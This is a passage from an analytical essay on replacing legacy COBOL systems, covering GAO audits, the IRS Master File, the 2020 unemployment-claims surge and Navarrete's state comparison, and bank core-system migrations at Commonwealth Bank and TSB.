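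GAO puts a lot of weight on plans, but its own follow-up gives reason to doubt how much they achieve. All eight agencies that lacked a complete plan in 2019 had written one by April 2024, but most of their systems were still unfinished. The Department of the Interior had a complete plan for its dam control system in 2019 and expected to finish in 2020. It dismissed the contractor in 2023 for not performing, after spending about $4.2 million, and now expects to finish in August 2027. Plans probably help, but agencies that can write good ones may just be better run or have easier systems.

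Most of the agencies with missing or partial plans said they were waiting for money, a contract or a decision from above. GAO recommended in 2016 that the White House budget office make agencies identify the systems they needed to replace, but the office never finished its guidance. GAO then turned to Congress, which it said had not acted by February 2026.

### What the money shows

About 80 per cent of federal IT spending goes on running existing systems. For fiscal year 2025, the 24 large agencies planned to spend $83 billion, or 79 per cent, this way. This share is a weak measure of how badly old systems have trapped the government, though people often cite it as one. A system that entered service last month counts as an existing system, and the budget office doesn't ask agencies how much they spend on legacy systems. The eleven worst systems account for less than 1 per cent of the $83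 billion. Lehman's similar figure for maintenance dates from 1977, when most COBOL systems were young, so a high share may be normal for organisations that use a lot of software.

The costs of individual systems say more. Four of the eleven entries give both a price for modernising and an expected yearly saving.

| System | In use since | Cost of modernising | Saving per year | Years to recover the cost |
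|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract payments | 1964 | $60–90m | $0.87–2.6m | 23–103 |
| Homeland Security biometrics | 1994 | $630m | $24m | 26 |
| Environmental Protection Agency radiation monitoring | 1973 | $2.5m | $0.17m | 15 |
| Interior dam controls | 2001 | $6.7m | $0.75m | 9 |

The last column is the cost divided by the saving, ignoring interest and the risk of failure. At the 5 per cent interest rate used in the earlier example, a saving of $24 million a year for ever is worth $480 million today, less than the biometrics project's $630 million cost. The Defense project would also lose money, even on its most favourable figures and if it were certain to succeed. Of the other seven systems, two are expected to save nothing and five have no estimate.

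On savings alone, officials would therefore be right to leave several of these systems in place. The case for replacing them depends on factors that are harder to value in money, such as security, growing demand and the retirement of the people who maintain them. There is also some reason to doubt the savings forecasts. In December 2023, GAO found that 24 projects backed by a federal modernisation fund expected to save about $756 million in total but had so far saved about $14.8 million.

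Defense officials are now testing whether software tools can translate the contract system's code into a modern language. Their department announced in 2000 that it would retire the system in October 2002, and they have since asked for modernisation money several times without success. Under the theory of waiting, a pilot like this is advisable, though the department has started it very late.

### The Individual Master File

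The Individual Master File is the IRS's authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts. Almost every other IRS system depends on its output, directly or indirectly, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). It dates from the 1960s, is written in assembly language and COBOL, and processes data largely in batches, so staff can't see an account in real time. It is probably the best-documented case of a government failing to replace an old system, because auditors have followed the attempts for decades.

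The IRS began trying to modernise in the 1970s, according to *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, a commentary by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group. Its biggest early effort, Tax Systems Modernization, started in the 1980s and cost more than $3 billion. In 1997 the agency admitted that much of the result did not work. GAO had warned about weak management and the lack of an overall technical design.

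In the next attempt, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), the IRS moved taxpayers to a new database in groups rather than all at once, starting with the simplest returns. The Master File handled everyone else. This reduced the early risk but left the hardest cases until last, and the agency had to run both systems in the meantime. It abandoned CADE in 2009.

CADE 2 began the same year. It copied taxpayer data into a modern database and was supposed to replace the old programs in stages. The IRS changed its plans several times, and the date for a key stage slipped from 2014 to 2023. It then suspended two programmes that were essential to replacing the Master File. The IRS had spent $2 billion between 2009 and September 2024, when it aimed to finish in fiscal year 2028.

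At that point the Master File plan passed all three of GAO's tests. In March 2025 the IRS paused all 23 of its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities, and in June it showed GAO a draft framework of nine initiatives to replace them. A shortage of funds can't fully explain the delays. Congress had already provided the money, and in fiscal year 2024 the agency spent $71 million less on the Master File than planned, partly because of contract changes and work it postponed to the following year. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers inside the IRS, partly blames procurement rules. She argued in a report described in FedScoop's *National Taxpayer Advocate pins some IRS modernization blame on procurement hurdles* that large federal technology purchases can take months or years when comparable private ones take weeks.

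The first two attempts ran into technical trouble. CADE 2 suffered as much from changes of direction as from technical problems, which fits the idea that leaders have short horizons. A project that needs fifteen years will outlast several commissioners and administrations, and each of them can restart it.

The work did not stop entirely. Before other programs post transactions to accounts, a series of "pre-posting" runs prepares them. According to the IRS's *Capital Investment Plan* for fiscal year 2027, the agency has converted runs 6 to 11 from old code to Java, and these now work in production. It used AI tools to improve the performance of the new Java code. A new processing engine has also carried out two important runs since mid-2025. The IRS still has to finish the pre-posting runs and start on the ones that finalise accounts. In 2026, 17 years after CADE 2 began, the Master File is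 partly translated and still in service.

The IRS reports that its computing infrastructure, including its mainframes, is available between 99.99 and 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows between 5 and 53 minutes of downtime a year. It also says that 2025 was its third filing season in a row without an outage caused by infrastructure. These self-reported figures measure whether the computers are running, not whether the programs are correct, but such high availability explains why managers could postpone replacement without an immediate disaster.

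The staff responsible for the Master File also update it for new tax laws every year, including the large tax law of 2025. IRS officials told GAO that adding features to their older tax systems takes a lot of effort, but they do it. This supports the view that frequent changes keep a team in practice.

The IRS is nonetheless losing this knowledge. It says that new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with its old languages and data structures, and that the employees who know them are eligible to retire. Between January 2025 and January 2026, 2,497 people, or 29 per cent of its technology staff, left, and the agency moved another 13 per cent to other work, according to the inspector general's figures in FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, told senators that the cuts had not harmed operations and that the 2026 filing season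 had been the most successful in history, which Senate Democrats disputed. One good season is weak evidence either way because, as Naur argued, the loss of experts shows only when someone asks for a change that only they could have made.

*Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that its headcount is mostly unchanged since, despite more than 4,000 hires in 2026. Its chief now wants an "AI-first IRS". The timing could be good if AI tools can help translate the remaining runs while the experts are still there to check the results. If the experts leave first, the IRS will have to judge the translation by comparing its outputs with the old program's, and no one will be able to explain why the old program produced the outputs it did.

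The IRS's other big systems are further behind. The National Taxpayers Union identified the two unnamed IRS systems on GAO's 2025 list as the Business Master File and the Integrated Data Retrieval System, and GAO's descriptions fit. The IRS put the cost of modernising the business file at $549 million, while an independent estimate was $1.25 billion. The retrieval system depends on COBOL and has 75,000 users. It costs $15 million a year to run, but the IRS needs $72 million just for a plan, prototypes and preliminary investigation, and expects the replacement to cost more to operate. In January 2022 the IRS wrote a strategy for retiring the system that had nine releases and no dates. Its 2027 investment plan still lists defining the scope of the work as a future objective.

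### Social Security and the promise of a rewrite in months

The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, nominated three systems for the 2025 audit, aged 39, 43 and 50, all using outdated languages. In February 2025 it told GAO that it had finished modernising the 43-year-old system a month earlier, that the 50-year-old one needed at least two more years, and that the 39-year-old one needed at least ten. The finished system is still among the 69 most in need of modernising, perhaps because the agency nominated it before the work ended, or because the agency modernised it without fully replacing it.

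In March 2025 Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned to move the agency's more than 60 million lines of COBOL to a modern language within months. In 2017 the agency had allowed about five years for modernising its core systems.

Besides writing the new code, someone has to show that the new programs give the same outputs as the old ones for every input that matters. For Social Security, those inputs include decades of earnings records and many generations of benefit rules, and an error could cut a pensioner's income. An agency that runs the old and new programs side by side for a year will see each annual adjustment only once, and a schedule of a few months might miss them altogether.

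By July 2025 the agency was telling GAO that it was still evaluating its legacy systems and would modernise them "in accordance with budgetary considerations". That sounds like routine maintenance planning, though the agency could be moving faster elsewhere. According to Business Report's *IRS chief reorganizing agency as the 2026 tax season approaches*, Bisignano also heads Social Security, so one person now leads the two agencies with perhaps the best-known COBOL problems in the federal government.

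### What an audit can't compare

Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that government departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable those systems were to attack. Like GAO, it depended on departments to report what they had, so the count would miss any system a department had lost track of.

Audits are good evidence of age, running costs, missing plans and repeated delays, because those leave records that outsiders can check. They are much weaker evidence that a replacement would have been better, because GAO selects systems that look bad and can't observe how the same agency would have done that year with a new system.

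The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records system, and abandoned the first three attempts. The fourth, a commercial product, reached five medical centres before the department paused the rollout in April 2023 because the system was not meeting the expectations of veterans and clinicians. GAO found in 2025 that satisfaction had improved but that users at those centres were still generally dissatisfied. An audit of the old system alone would have found plenty of reasons to replace it, but would not have shown whether the replacement would satisfy its users.

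Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the 2025 audit, has some sympathy with agencies that move slowly. "I don't want the government to have the newest, flashiest tech," he said in GAO's 2025 podcast interview *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* He blamed the delays on the size of the systems and on shortages of money and expertise, but thought the government had put off the work for far too long. He may well be right, but we can't tell from the audits how much better off the public would be if agencies had acted sooner. A better test would compare old and new systems under the same pressure at the same time, such as those in state unemployment offices in 2020.

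## What the 2020 surge in unemployment claims showed

In spring 2020, a surge in claims put heavy pressure on the unemployment systems of all fifty states within the same few weeks. Some of these systems ran on COBOL and some did not, so researchers could compare old and newer systems doing the same job at the same time. GAO's auditors could not make this comparison among federal agencies.

### Record claims and new rules

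From 1967, when records began, to early 2020, Americans never filed more than 695,000 new unemployment claims in a week. In the week ending 4 April 2020 they filed 6.6 million, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the three-week total passed 16 million, equal to a tenth of the US workforce. The fullest study of what followed is *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2026), by Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. It notes that new claims for unemployment insurance (UI) stayed above the old record in every remaining week of 2020. Some of these were probably repeat claims from people who could not tell whether their first attempt had worked.

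Congress changed the rules at the same time. The CARES Act added $600 a week to every claimant's benefit from April until 31 July and extended benefits by 13 weeks. It also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed, gig and contract workers, whom regular unemployment insurance did not cover.

These changes would have made very different demands on an overnight batch run. To pay the extra $600, a program could add a fixed sum to each payment. The new programme for the self-employed was much harder to fit in, because an ordinary run looks up each claimant in the file of wages that employers report, and a self-employed driver has no employer. The state had only weeks to find another way to establish what such people had earned.

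By the end of May, only 57 per cent of the 33 million people who had sought benefits had received any help, according to Century Foundation figures in The Markup.

### Why everyone got the same $600

Many policymakers would have preferred to raise the replacement rate, the share of past earnings that benefits replace. According to Navarrete, they knew that state systems were old and slow, and that this change would have greatly delayed payments. So they chose a flat amount for everybody, although most claimants then received more than they had earned at work.

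Wisconsin's formula from the first section, 4 per cent of wages in the highest-paid quarter up to $370 a week, shows how uneven the result was.

| Wages in best quarter | Weekly wage | Regular benefit | Benefit with $600 | Share of wage replaced | Supplement that would have replaced the wage exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $385 | $200 | $800 | 208% | $185 |
| $10,000 | $769 | $370 | $970 | 126% | $399 |
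| $20,000 | $1,538 | $370 | $970 | 63% | $1,168 |

The program that writes payments would need each person's weekly wage to pay the amounts in the last column. An earlier program in the run may have used that figure without passing it on. States also measure earnings differently, some by a worker's highest-paid quarter and some by the highest two, so programmers in each state would have had to write and test their own version.

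Navarrete's source for this account is a personal communication from Wendell Primus, a senior adviser to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. This is one participant's recollection, and Congress may have had other reasons for choosing a flat supplement. It had also used one, of $25 a week, after the 2008 financial crisis. But if Primus is right, old software limited what the law could offer even in states with new systems, because a national rule had to work in the slowest state. That effect wouldn't show up in a comparison between states, since everybody got the same $600.

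### New Jersey's appeal for programmers

New Jersey's weekly unemployment claims jumped to 155,000 in March and then to nearly 214,000, according to WPG Talk Radio's *How NJ Cleaned Up its Unemployment Mess Since COVID*. On 4 April, Governor Phil Murphy asked for help at his daily briefing. The state was already recruiting volunteer health workers, and he told his staff to add a page for people with COBOL skills, WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* reported. He said the state had systems more than 40 years old and that one question for the inquest would be "how did we get here where we literally needed COBOL programmers?" Part of the answer is that lawmakers had ignored warnings that the old system could cause trouble in a crisis, according to News 12's *Lawmakers ignored warnings that NJ’s outdated unemployment system could cause problems*.

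Retired programmers responded quickly. A company called COBOL Cowboys had a roster of 350 IT veterans, and its 78-year-old founder told Michigan Public (2020) that he was ready to send them. However, New Jersey ended up hiring no COBOL developers, according to *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020), a blog post by Ad Hoc, a software company that works for governments.

### Comparing 28 states with 22

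One state's experience can't show whether old systems did worse in general, so Navarrete compared all fifty. He classified 28 states as using COBOL in their benefit systems in 2020 and 22 as not using it. He relied on news articles for 26 states and emails from officials for seven. He counted another 13 as not using COBOL because a technical centre run by the association of state workforce agencies listed them as modernised. For the last four, he used a freedom-of-information request, two official reports and a job advertisement that asked for COBOL skills.

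Using news articles could bias the results. Reporters had most reason to ask what language a system used when it was failing, so the group might be missing COBOL states that coped well. The bias is probably small, because Navarrete gets similar results with the association's list of antiquated systems, which would reclassify only Alabama and Nebraska.

His main measure is spending on credit and debit cards. If benefits arrive late, people who have lost their jobs spend less, and local businesses lose income. The data cover about 10 per cent of US card spending, by day and state. Each figure is the change since January 2020, adjusted for the seasonal pattern in 2019.

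He then used two-way fixed effects, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose that spending in two states stays at its January level until 13 March, when the president declared a national emergency, and then runs 10 per cent below that level in the COBOL state and 7 per cent below it in the other. The COBOL state might have lost 7 per cent anyway because of the pandemic, so the estimated effect of the old system is the remaining 3 points. Across fifty states and 335 days, the method removes fixed differences between states and anything that affected all states equally on a given day, then measures the average gap that opened between COBOL states and the others after 13 March.

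This comparison works only if spending in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the surge and the new rules (the parallel-trends assumption). The groups moved together between 1 February and 12 March, and annual figures for 2012 to 2019 look similar too. But ordinary years can't show how the two groups would react to a pandemic. COBOL states leaned more Democratic, and people there were more cautious and stayed home more, so they would have spent less in restaurants even if every benefit had arrived on time.

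Navarrete addressed this by adjusting for Donald Trump's share of each state's 2016 vote, as a stand-in for caution about the virus and for state policy. This reduced the estimate by about a third. Adding more controls changed it only slightly, as the table shows.

| What the comparison allows for | Extra fall in card spending in COBOL states |
|---|---|
| State and day only | 4.1 points |
| Also the 2016 vote | 2.8 points |
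| Also Covid cases and deaths | 2.8 points |
| Also industry mix, urban share, benefit generosity, poverty and education | 2.6 points |
| Also the unemployment rate | 2.4 points |

Navarrete prefers the estimate of 2.8 points. He also compared the two groups on three other large sources of federal help (small-business loans, stimulus payments and food assistance) and found no significant difference.

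### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate of 2.8 points is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range from about 0.2 to 5.4 points. Navarrete also labelled 28 states as COBOL states at random, 1,000 times, and compared the resulting gaps with the real one. The real gap was significant at the 10 per cent level, which is suggestive but weaker than the usual 5 per cent standard.

The regression weights states by population, and the raw gap is 4.1 points. In Navarrete's summary figures, which count every state equally, the average gap from February to December is only about 2 points. Large COBOL states such as California therefore account for much of the effect, and they differed from the rest of the country in many ways during 2020.

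The pattern by income also fits the theory poorly. Spending fell more in COBOL states among people in the second and third quarters of the income scale, by 3.2 and 2.7 points. In the bottom quarter, where late benefits should hurt most, the estimate is 1.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Navarrete suggests that the data for this group are noisier, or that the poorest claimants kept pursuing their applications because they needed the money for rent and food.

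Spending also did not catch up when the late money arrived. The gap was widest 11 weeks after the emergency declaration, at 4.4 points, and was still 2.4 points at the end of December. Navarrete argues that late benefits stimulate the economy less because households save more of them. Lasting differences in caution would produce the same pattern.

The size of the gap is a further reason to doubt that late payments explain all of it. Navarrete cites research by Peter Ganong and colleagues, who estimated that the $600 supplement raised total consumer spending by 2.7 per cent. Card purchases are about half of consumer spending, so Navarrete's own estimate amounts to a loss in COBOL states of roughly 1.4 per cent of the total, about half of what the entire supplement added. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because his includes knock-on effects on local businesses and Ganong's does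 not. Still, that is a large loss to attribute to the difference between two groups of systems that were both paying late.

### Late payments

States report to the US Department of Labor how long each first payment takes, but they group all delays over 70 days together. From January 2019 to February 2020, less than 2.5 per cent of claims took that long in both COBOL and non-COBOL states, and the share was smaller in COBOL states. In each of the last six months of 2020, the share was over 15 per cent in both groups.

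After the surge, the share of payments later than 70 days rose more in COBOL states than in other states. The difference was 2.1 percentage points with the control for the 2016 vote and 3.8 to 4.0 points with the fuller set of controls. Navarrete found a similar gap, of 3.1 to 4.4 points, in payments at least five weeks late.

Across all states, an average of 18.7 per cent of first payments between June and December took more than 70 days. Most of the increase in delays was therefore not caused by COBOL. If every COBOL state had performed like the average modernised state, many people would still have waited more than two months.

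Some people may have given up on claiming. Navarrete estimates that 4.5 million people in COBOL states did so, but the effect disappears when he controls for how generous each state's benefits were. He describes this evidence as only suggestive.

### From 2.8 points to $40 billion

To convert the spending gap into dollars, Navarrete took a year's consumer spending in the 28 states and left out categories that people seldom pay for by card, such as housing and health care. He multiplied the rest by 2.8 per cent and by 121/365, for the roughly 121 days from April to July when the $600 was available. This gave $40 billion in 2019 dollars, about 0.3 per cent of those states' GDP, so the yearly spending he started with must have been about $4.3 trillion.

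His introduction gives the $40 billion figure for March to December, but the calculation covers only April to July. An earlier version on the Brookings Institution's website, *COBOLing together UI benefits*, gave at least $105 billion for 13 March to 31 December. The shorter period accounts for most of the reduction, since $40 billion over 121 days would be about $97 billion over 294. The estimated effect was also larger in the 2021 version. The abstract in Slashdot's *COBOLing Together Unemployment Insurance Benefits* gives a 4.4-point fall in spending and a loss of $181 billion in 2012 dollars.

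Writers may cite different versions. *Don't Inhale* (Larson, 2026), a WIRED column that compares COBOL to asbestos, repeated the $105 billion figure and attributed it to "COBOL's inefficiencies". Navarrete is more careful and says he can't attribute all of the difference to the language, because he uses COBOL as a marker for an old system as a whole, which may also have had a poor website, no mobile version and ageing equipment. He also calls the dollar figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It treats every dollar of missing spending as a dollar of lost GDP, although some of that money would have bought imports.

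### Did the COBOL fail?

Mar Hicks, a historian of technology, argued in *Built to Last* (2020) that politicians blamed the wrong part of the system. According to Hicks, New Jersey's failures came from the website where people filed claims, which was written in Java, a much newer language, while the COBOL programs behind it kept working.

There is good evidence that New Jersey's trouble lay outside its COBOL mainframe. Marianne Bellotti, a programmer who had worked on government systems for years and observed New Jersey's, said that the web application between the mainframe and the outside world "sort of fell apart" (Boing Boing, *Why COBOL will never die*, 2020). Ad Hoc also blamed a system that could not process online forms on the scale required, rather than COBOL.

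Hicks also blamed budget cuts, arguing that states had laid off the people who maintained their systems, then told the public that programmers with obsolete skills had retired. *Legacy Attitudes* (2021), from the Nebraska Office of the CIO, similarly blamed states for neglecting their systems over many years, and denied that COBOL and mainframes were legacy technology.

Hicks's argument has a gap, because if the COBOL programs ran well without their programmers, the layoffs can't have harmed that part of the system during the surge. Hicks replies that the missing staff would probably have used their Java skills to repair the website. That is possible, but then the harm came from losing people who knew the whole system, whatever language they wrote in. Hicks also relies on COBOL's readability, and quotes a retired programmer's view that almost anyone competent could follow decades-old code.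 But a competent programmer could follow each line and still not know why a rule is there.

Navarrete's data on late payments also suggest that the website was not the only cause of delay. The Labor Department's measure starts when someone files a claim, so it leaves out the days people spent trying to load a page. COBOL states were still slower after that point. A bad website could contribute indirectly, because confusing questions lead to wrong answers that staff have to investigate later. But something behind the website was also slower, and Wisconsin's experience suggests what it was.

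### Wisconsin's rejected claims

In 2020, Wisconsin's benefit system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had extended many times over 50 years. In June the state was still processing claims filed in March.

The main trouble was with claims that the system could not handle automatically. It normally rejected between 50,000 and 100,000 a year, but in 2020 it rejected more than 250,000. Each one went to an employee in the Adjustment and Special Programs unit, which grew from 16 people to 140. The number of rejected claims per person fell from at least 3,000 in a normal year to about 1,800, presumably in part because many of the staff were new. Navarrete attributes the staff growing faster than the rejections to the new federal programmes, which made each case more complicated and slower to resolve.

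The state's own procedures made matters worse. Claimants could submit documents only by post or fax, and staff typed them into the mainframe by hand, according to Hamilton Consulting's *Wisconsin unemployment system will get yearly checkups after overhaul*. Amy Pechacek, who ran the department, told Route Fifty in *A 50-year-old Unemployment System (Finally) Nears an Overhaul* (2021) that people had waited too long because they answered a question incorrectly and triggered an investigation.

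COBOL did not require any of this, since a state can accept uploaded documents and write clearer questions while keeping its mainframe. But if the programs are hard to change, managers tend to give new or unusual cases to people, because they can train a clerk faster than they can safely change the code. In normal years this is cheap enough that nobody objects. In 2020 Wisconsin had to hire and train more than a hundred people during a pandemic to handle these cases.

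### Modern systems that failed

Florida replaced its old system with a new one, CONNECT, in 2013, but still lacked the capacity to handle the 2020 surge. Navarrete counts Florida among the 22 states without COBOL, yet IEEE Spectrum listed it among the states whose computers were inundated with new claims. CONNECT's website failed so badly that the state went back to handing out paper forms.

Some of the difficulty of claiming benefits may have been deliberate, and a state can build obstacles into a new system as easily as an old one. Navarrete suggests that states with less generous benefits, such as Florida, may use extra paperwork and requirements to make claiming harder. Florida paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks before the pandemic, while New Jersey paid up to $713 a week for 26 weeks.

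Michigan's failure happened years earlier, without any surge. In October 2013 the state launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared what claimants and their employers reported and accused people of fraud when the two did not match. One method spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits, this method counted $500 in wages for each of the 13 weeks, so the claimant appeared to have been working while on benefits. MiDAS sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a failure to respond as guilt. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount.

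Michigan later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93 per cent were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by the people affected. MiDAS was up to date and kept running, so an audit of ageing systems would have had little reason to list it. It applied a bad rule quickly and to everybody, and the state had removed the clerks who might have noticed.

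### Where the states stand in 2026

Navarrete estimates that all 28 COBOL states could have modernised for less than $500 million, a small fraction of the $40 billion. He based this on Wisconsin's 2021 contract with Flexion, a software company. The contract would cost $16.5 million if the state renewed it every year, and 28 times that is $462 million.

Wisconsin's later experience suggests that this figure was too low. By the end of March 2026, the state had spent $52.4 million of an $80.8 million federal allocation on a wider set of projects than the original contract, according to Blumenfeld and Pechacek (2026), in *2021 Wisconsin Act 4 Quarterly Report*. The two department heads told legislators that the allocation was not enough for the full job. If every COBOL state needed as much as Wisconsin was allocated, the total would be about $2.3 billion. That is far below $40 billion, but a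 fair comparison would also count the chance that a project fails.

The work has moved slowly. Flexion set up secure cloud infrastructure, mapped dependencies within the mainframe and built a new benefits calculator, according to Urban Milwaukee's *DWD Announces Advancements in Unemployment Insurance Modernization*. The state is now building a module that takes claims the old system can't process, works out the answer and passes it back. This is a sensible first target, since those claims overwhelmed the staff in 2020. Officials also plan to convert the mainframe code to a modern language, but say they don't have the money to make the converted code ready for real use.

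Part of the shortfall arose in May 2025, when the Labor Department cancelled $29 million of Wisconsin's grants without notice as part of a plan to end $675 million in grants to more than 30 states and territories, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development. The state legislature's finance committee did not replace the money. The state department reduced the project's scope and expected to finish in autumn 2026, when its remaining federal funds end. In May 2026 the governor's administration asked for the grants back for the fourth time (Office of Governor Tony Evers, *Gov. Evers AGAIN Urges Trump Administration to Restore Funding*, 2026). The theory of short horizons predicts trouble like this when a project lasts longer than its funding.

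New Jersey chose to make a series of small improvements rather than one large replacement. *New Jersey’s Worker centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report from Rutgers University's Heldrich Center, found that the first of these had made claiming easier. Larson implied in 2026 that the state still had not replaced its COBOL system. States with newer systems have also had to keep modernising. Florida's legislature passed a law in 2021 to modernise CONNECT, and in late 2022, nine years after MiDAS went live, Michigan signed a contract to replace it.

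### Daily running and sudden change

Before the surge, states using COBOL had slightly fewer very late payments than other states, so ordinary performance in 2019 gave no reason to prefer the new systems. Similarly, the IRS's figures on how rarely its computers stop describe daily operation and give little idea of how long it would take to add a new rule.

The theory of lost knowledge predicts that a system nobody understands will cope better with extra claims than with new rules. Events in 2020 were broadly consistent with this. New Jersey's mainframe seems to have handled the volume that reached it, while Wisconsin struggled most with cases that the new programmes had complicated. Congress avoided a percentage formula because it expected states to take too long to program one. But the extra claims and the new rules arrived within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.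 The payment data also cover only regular unemployment insurance, not the new programme for the self-employed, where the rules changed most.

The surge also shortened the time available to change the systems. Normally, when a state needs a year to change its benefit formula, the legislature can set a later start date. In April 2020, claimants had rent to pay within weeks. The code and staff were the same as in February, when the staff could maintain the system well enough, but they could no longer change it in time. Whether a team can maintain a system therefore depends partly on the tightest deadline it will face, which nobody knows in advance.

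States could measure how quickly they can add a new benefit before the next surge in claims. An agency could invent a benefit, give its staff the rules and count the days until a test copy of the system pays the right amounts to a few hundred made-up claimants, including some with no employer. The test would cost much less than replacing the system, and it would work equally well on a COBOL mainframe, on CONNECT or on code that only an AI agent had ever edited.

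## What happened when banks replaced their core systems

Several large banks have replaced their core banking systems, and regulators stepped in after problems at a few of them. These cases allow a comparison of the same organisation before and after the change, which the comparison between states could not provide. The records are fullest for Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the British bank TSB. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) kept its old system and still had a disaster. Deutsche Bank moved the customers of its subsidiary Postbank onto its own platform, and Mizuho in Japan built a new core and then had repeated outages.

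### Commonwealth Bank: one group of accounts at a time

In April 2008, Commonwealth Bank (2008) announced that it would remove systems that had supported it for more than 45 years. It wanted to process transactions immediately instead of the next business day, and to launch products faster. It had already spent two years on research. It bought a standard banking package from the German software company SAP, hired the consulting firm Accenture to help install it, and forecast a cost of about A$580 million over four years. To limit the risk, it kept its internet banking and the system its branch staff used, so that only the back end would change.

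Commonwealth Bank's *Core Banking Modernisation* (2011), a presentation to investors, describes the order of the work. The bank launched the new platform with a new type of savings account for first-time home buyers, which had no history to convert. It then moved 53 million customer records, about a million term deposits, and 10 million everyday savings and transaction accounts, in that order. Business accounts were due in 2011 and loans in 2012. Simple products came early, so staff could learn on term deposits, which do little besides earn interest until a fixed date.

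The bank also reduced how much old behaviour it had to reproduce. Before moving the retail accounts, staff cleaned up more than 500,000 of them and cut the bank's retail products from 16 to 9. When a bank closes or merges a product, nobody has to find that product's rules in the old code. But the bank has to persuade customers to accept different terms, which a state can't do with a benefit formula set by law.

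Even so, the managers told investors that their biggest issue was no longer execution but "legacy", meaning 40 years of accumulated systems, including undocumented applications. They had bought a finished package, hired experienced installers and paid for two years of preparation, but they still had to work out what their own programs did.

No regulator held an inquiry, so nearly everything known about the project comes from the bank and the trade press. The bank reported that moving 10 million accounts caused little disruption to customers. Banking Day's *CBA relishes more agile systems* describes a later internal crash that followed a "routine software upgrade" and needed a manual fix. The chief executive, Ian Narev, said customers had barely noticed.

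Commonwealth Bank's *Results Presentation* (2011) reports that the most serious computer incidents fell from 66 in 2006 to 3 in the half-year to December 2010. This is not strong evidence for the new system, because business accounts and loans were still on the old core at that point and the retail accounts had only recently left it. Most of the improvement must have come from running the old systems better.

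### The price that researchers quote

*Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the project as a five-year migration that cost $749.9 million. A Reuters story carried in Firstpost, *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017), gave the cost as "more than 1 billion Australian dollars", with $749.9 million as the conversion. The precision of the US dollar figure is therefore misleading, because it is 1 billion Australian dollars converted at the April 2017 exchange rate, without the "more than".

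The bank's own forecasts rose in steps.

| Date | Forecast cost | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | A$580m | Original four-year plan |
| 2009 | A$730m | Two subsidiaries, ASB and Bankwest, added |
| August 2010 | A$1,029m | |
| February 2011 | About A$1,100m | More functions and more complexity |

The 2009 figure comes from Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket*, and the 2010 figure from Computerworld's *Commbank IT modernisation spending tips $1.1b*. The final forecast was 90 per cent above the first. The bank said larger benefits would offset the extra cost, so the business case hadn't changed. That is possible, but a bank halfway through a migration is unlikely to tell investors anything else.

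The final bill may have been higher still. The bank spent A$368 million on the project in the year to June 2012 and A$200 million the next year, according to iTnews' *CommBank leverages technology for record profit*. Those two years account for more than half of A$1.1 billion, though the bank built the platform and moved its retail customers in the three years before. Narev declared the overhaul complete at the 2012 annual meeting and said it had taken five years and over A$1 billion. iTnews' *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete* noted that the bank had not revealed the total.

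The Australian dollar was worth about one US dollar for much of 2011 and 2012, so a better conversion of A$1.1 billion is about US$1.1 billion. Using $749.9 million to estimate what a large bank would pay gives a figure about a third too low.

The completion date is also unclear. Commonwealth Bank's *Profit Announcement* (2013) described a six-year implementation that finished in the year to June 2013. But the bank's 2011 timetable had left the subsidiaries until 2013 or later, so the finished work probably covered only the main Australian bank.

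### TSB: five million customers in one weekend

Lloyds Banking Group split off TSB in 2014, but TSB still ran on the Lloyds platform under a contract that could last until 2024. The platform was stable and could handle everything a large retail bank does, according to the *Final Notice* (2022), a ruling by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England body that supervises banks' safety. But TSB was paying a competitor for it, several hundred million pounds a year according to Computer Weekly, and could not change it as freely as it wanted.

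TSB could have asked for a copy of the Lloyds platform and had another company run it. But the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, and a central aim of the purchase was to move TSB to a British version of Sabadell's own platform, Proteo. TSB expected to save £160 million a year. This fits the theory of switching costs, since a takeover prompted the move.

TSB committed to the project in December 2015 and set 5 November 2017 as the date for the move. Managers had planned backwards from that date instead of working out how long the work would take, and they later acknowledged that they had chosen it with very little information. In September 2017 they admitted that they would miss it. They publicly announced a new date, the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before the board approved the new plan.

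TSB moved some functions to the new platform early but planned to move most customers and their data together over a weekend in April 2018. Once the data had moved, going back would be largely impossible. More than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people worked on the platform, according to ITPro's *TSB's IT disaster pinned on 'big bang' approach to migration*. Sabadell's IT company, SABIS, was in charge of them, although it had never managed British subcontractors before.

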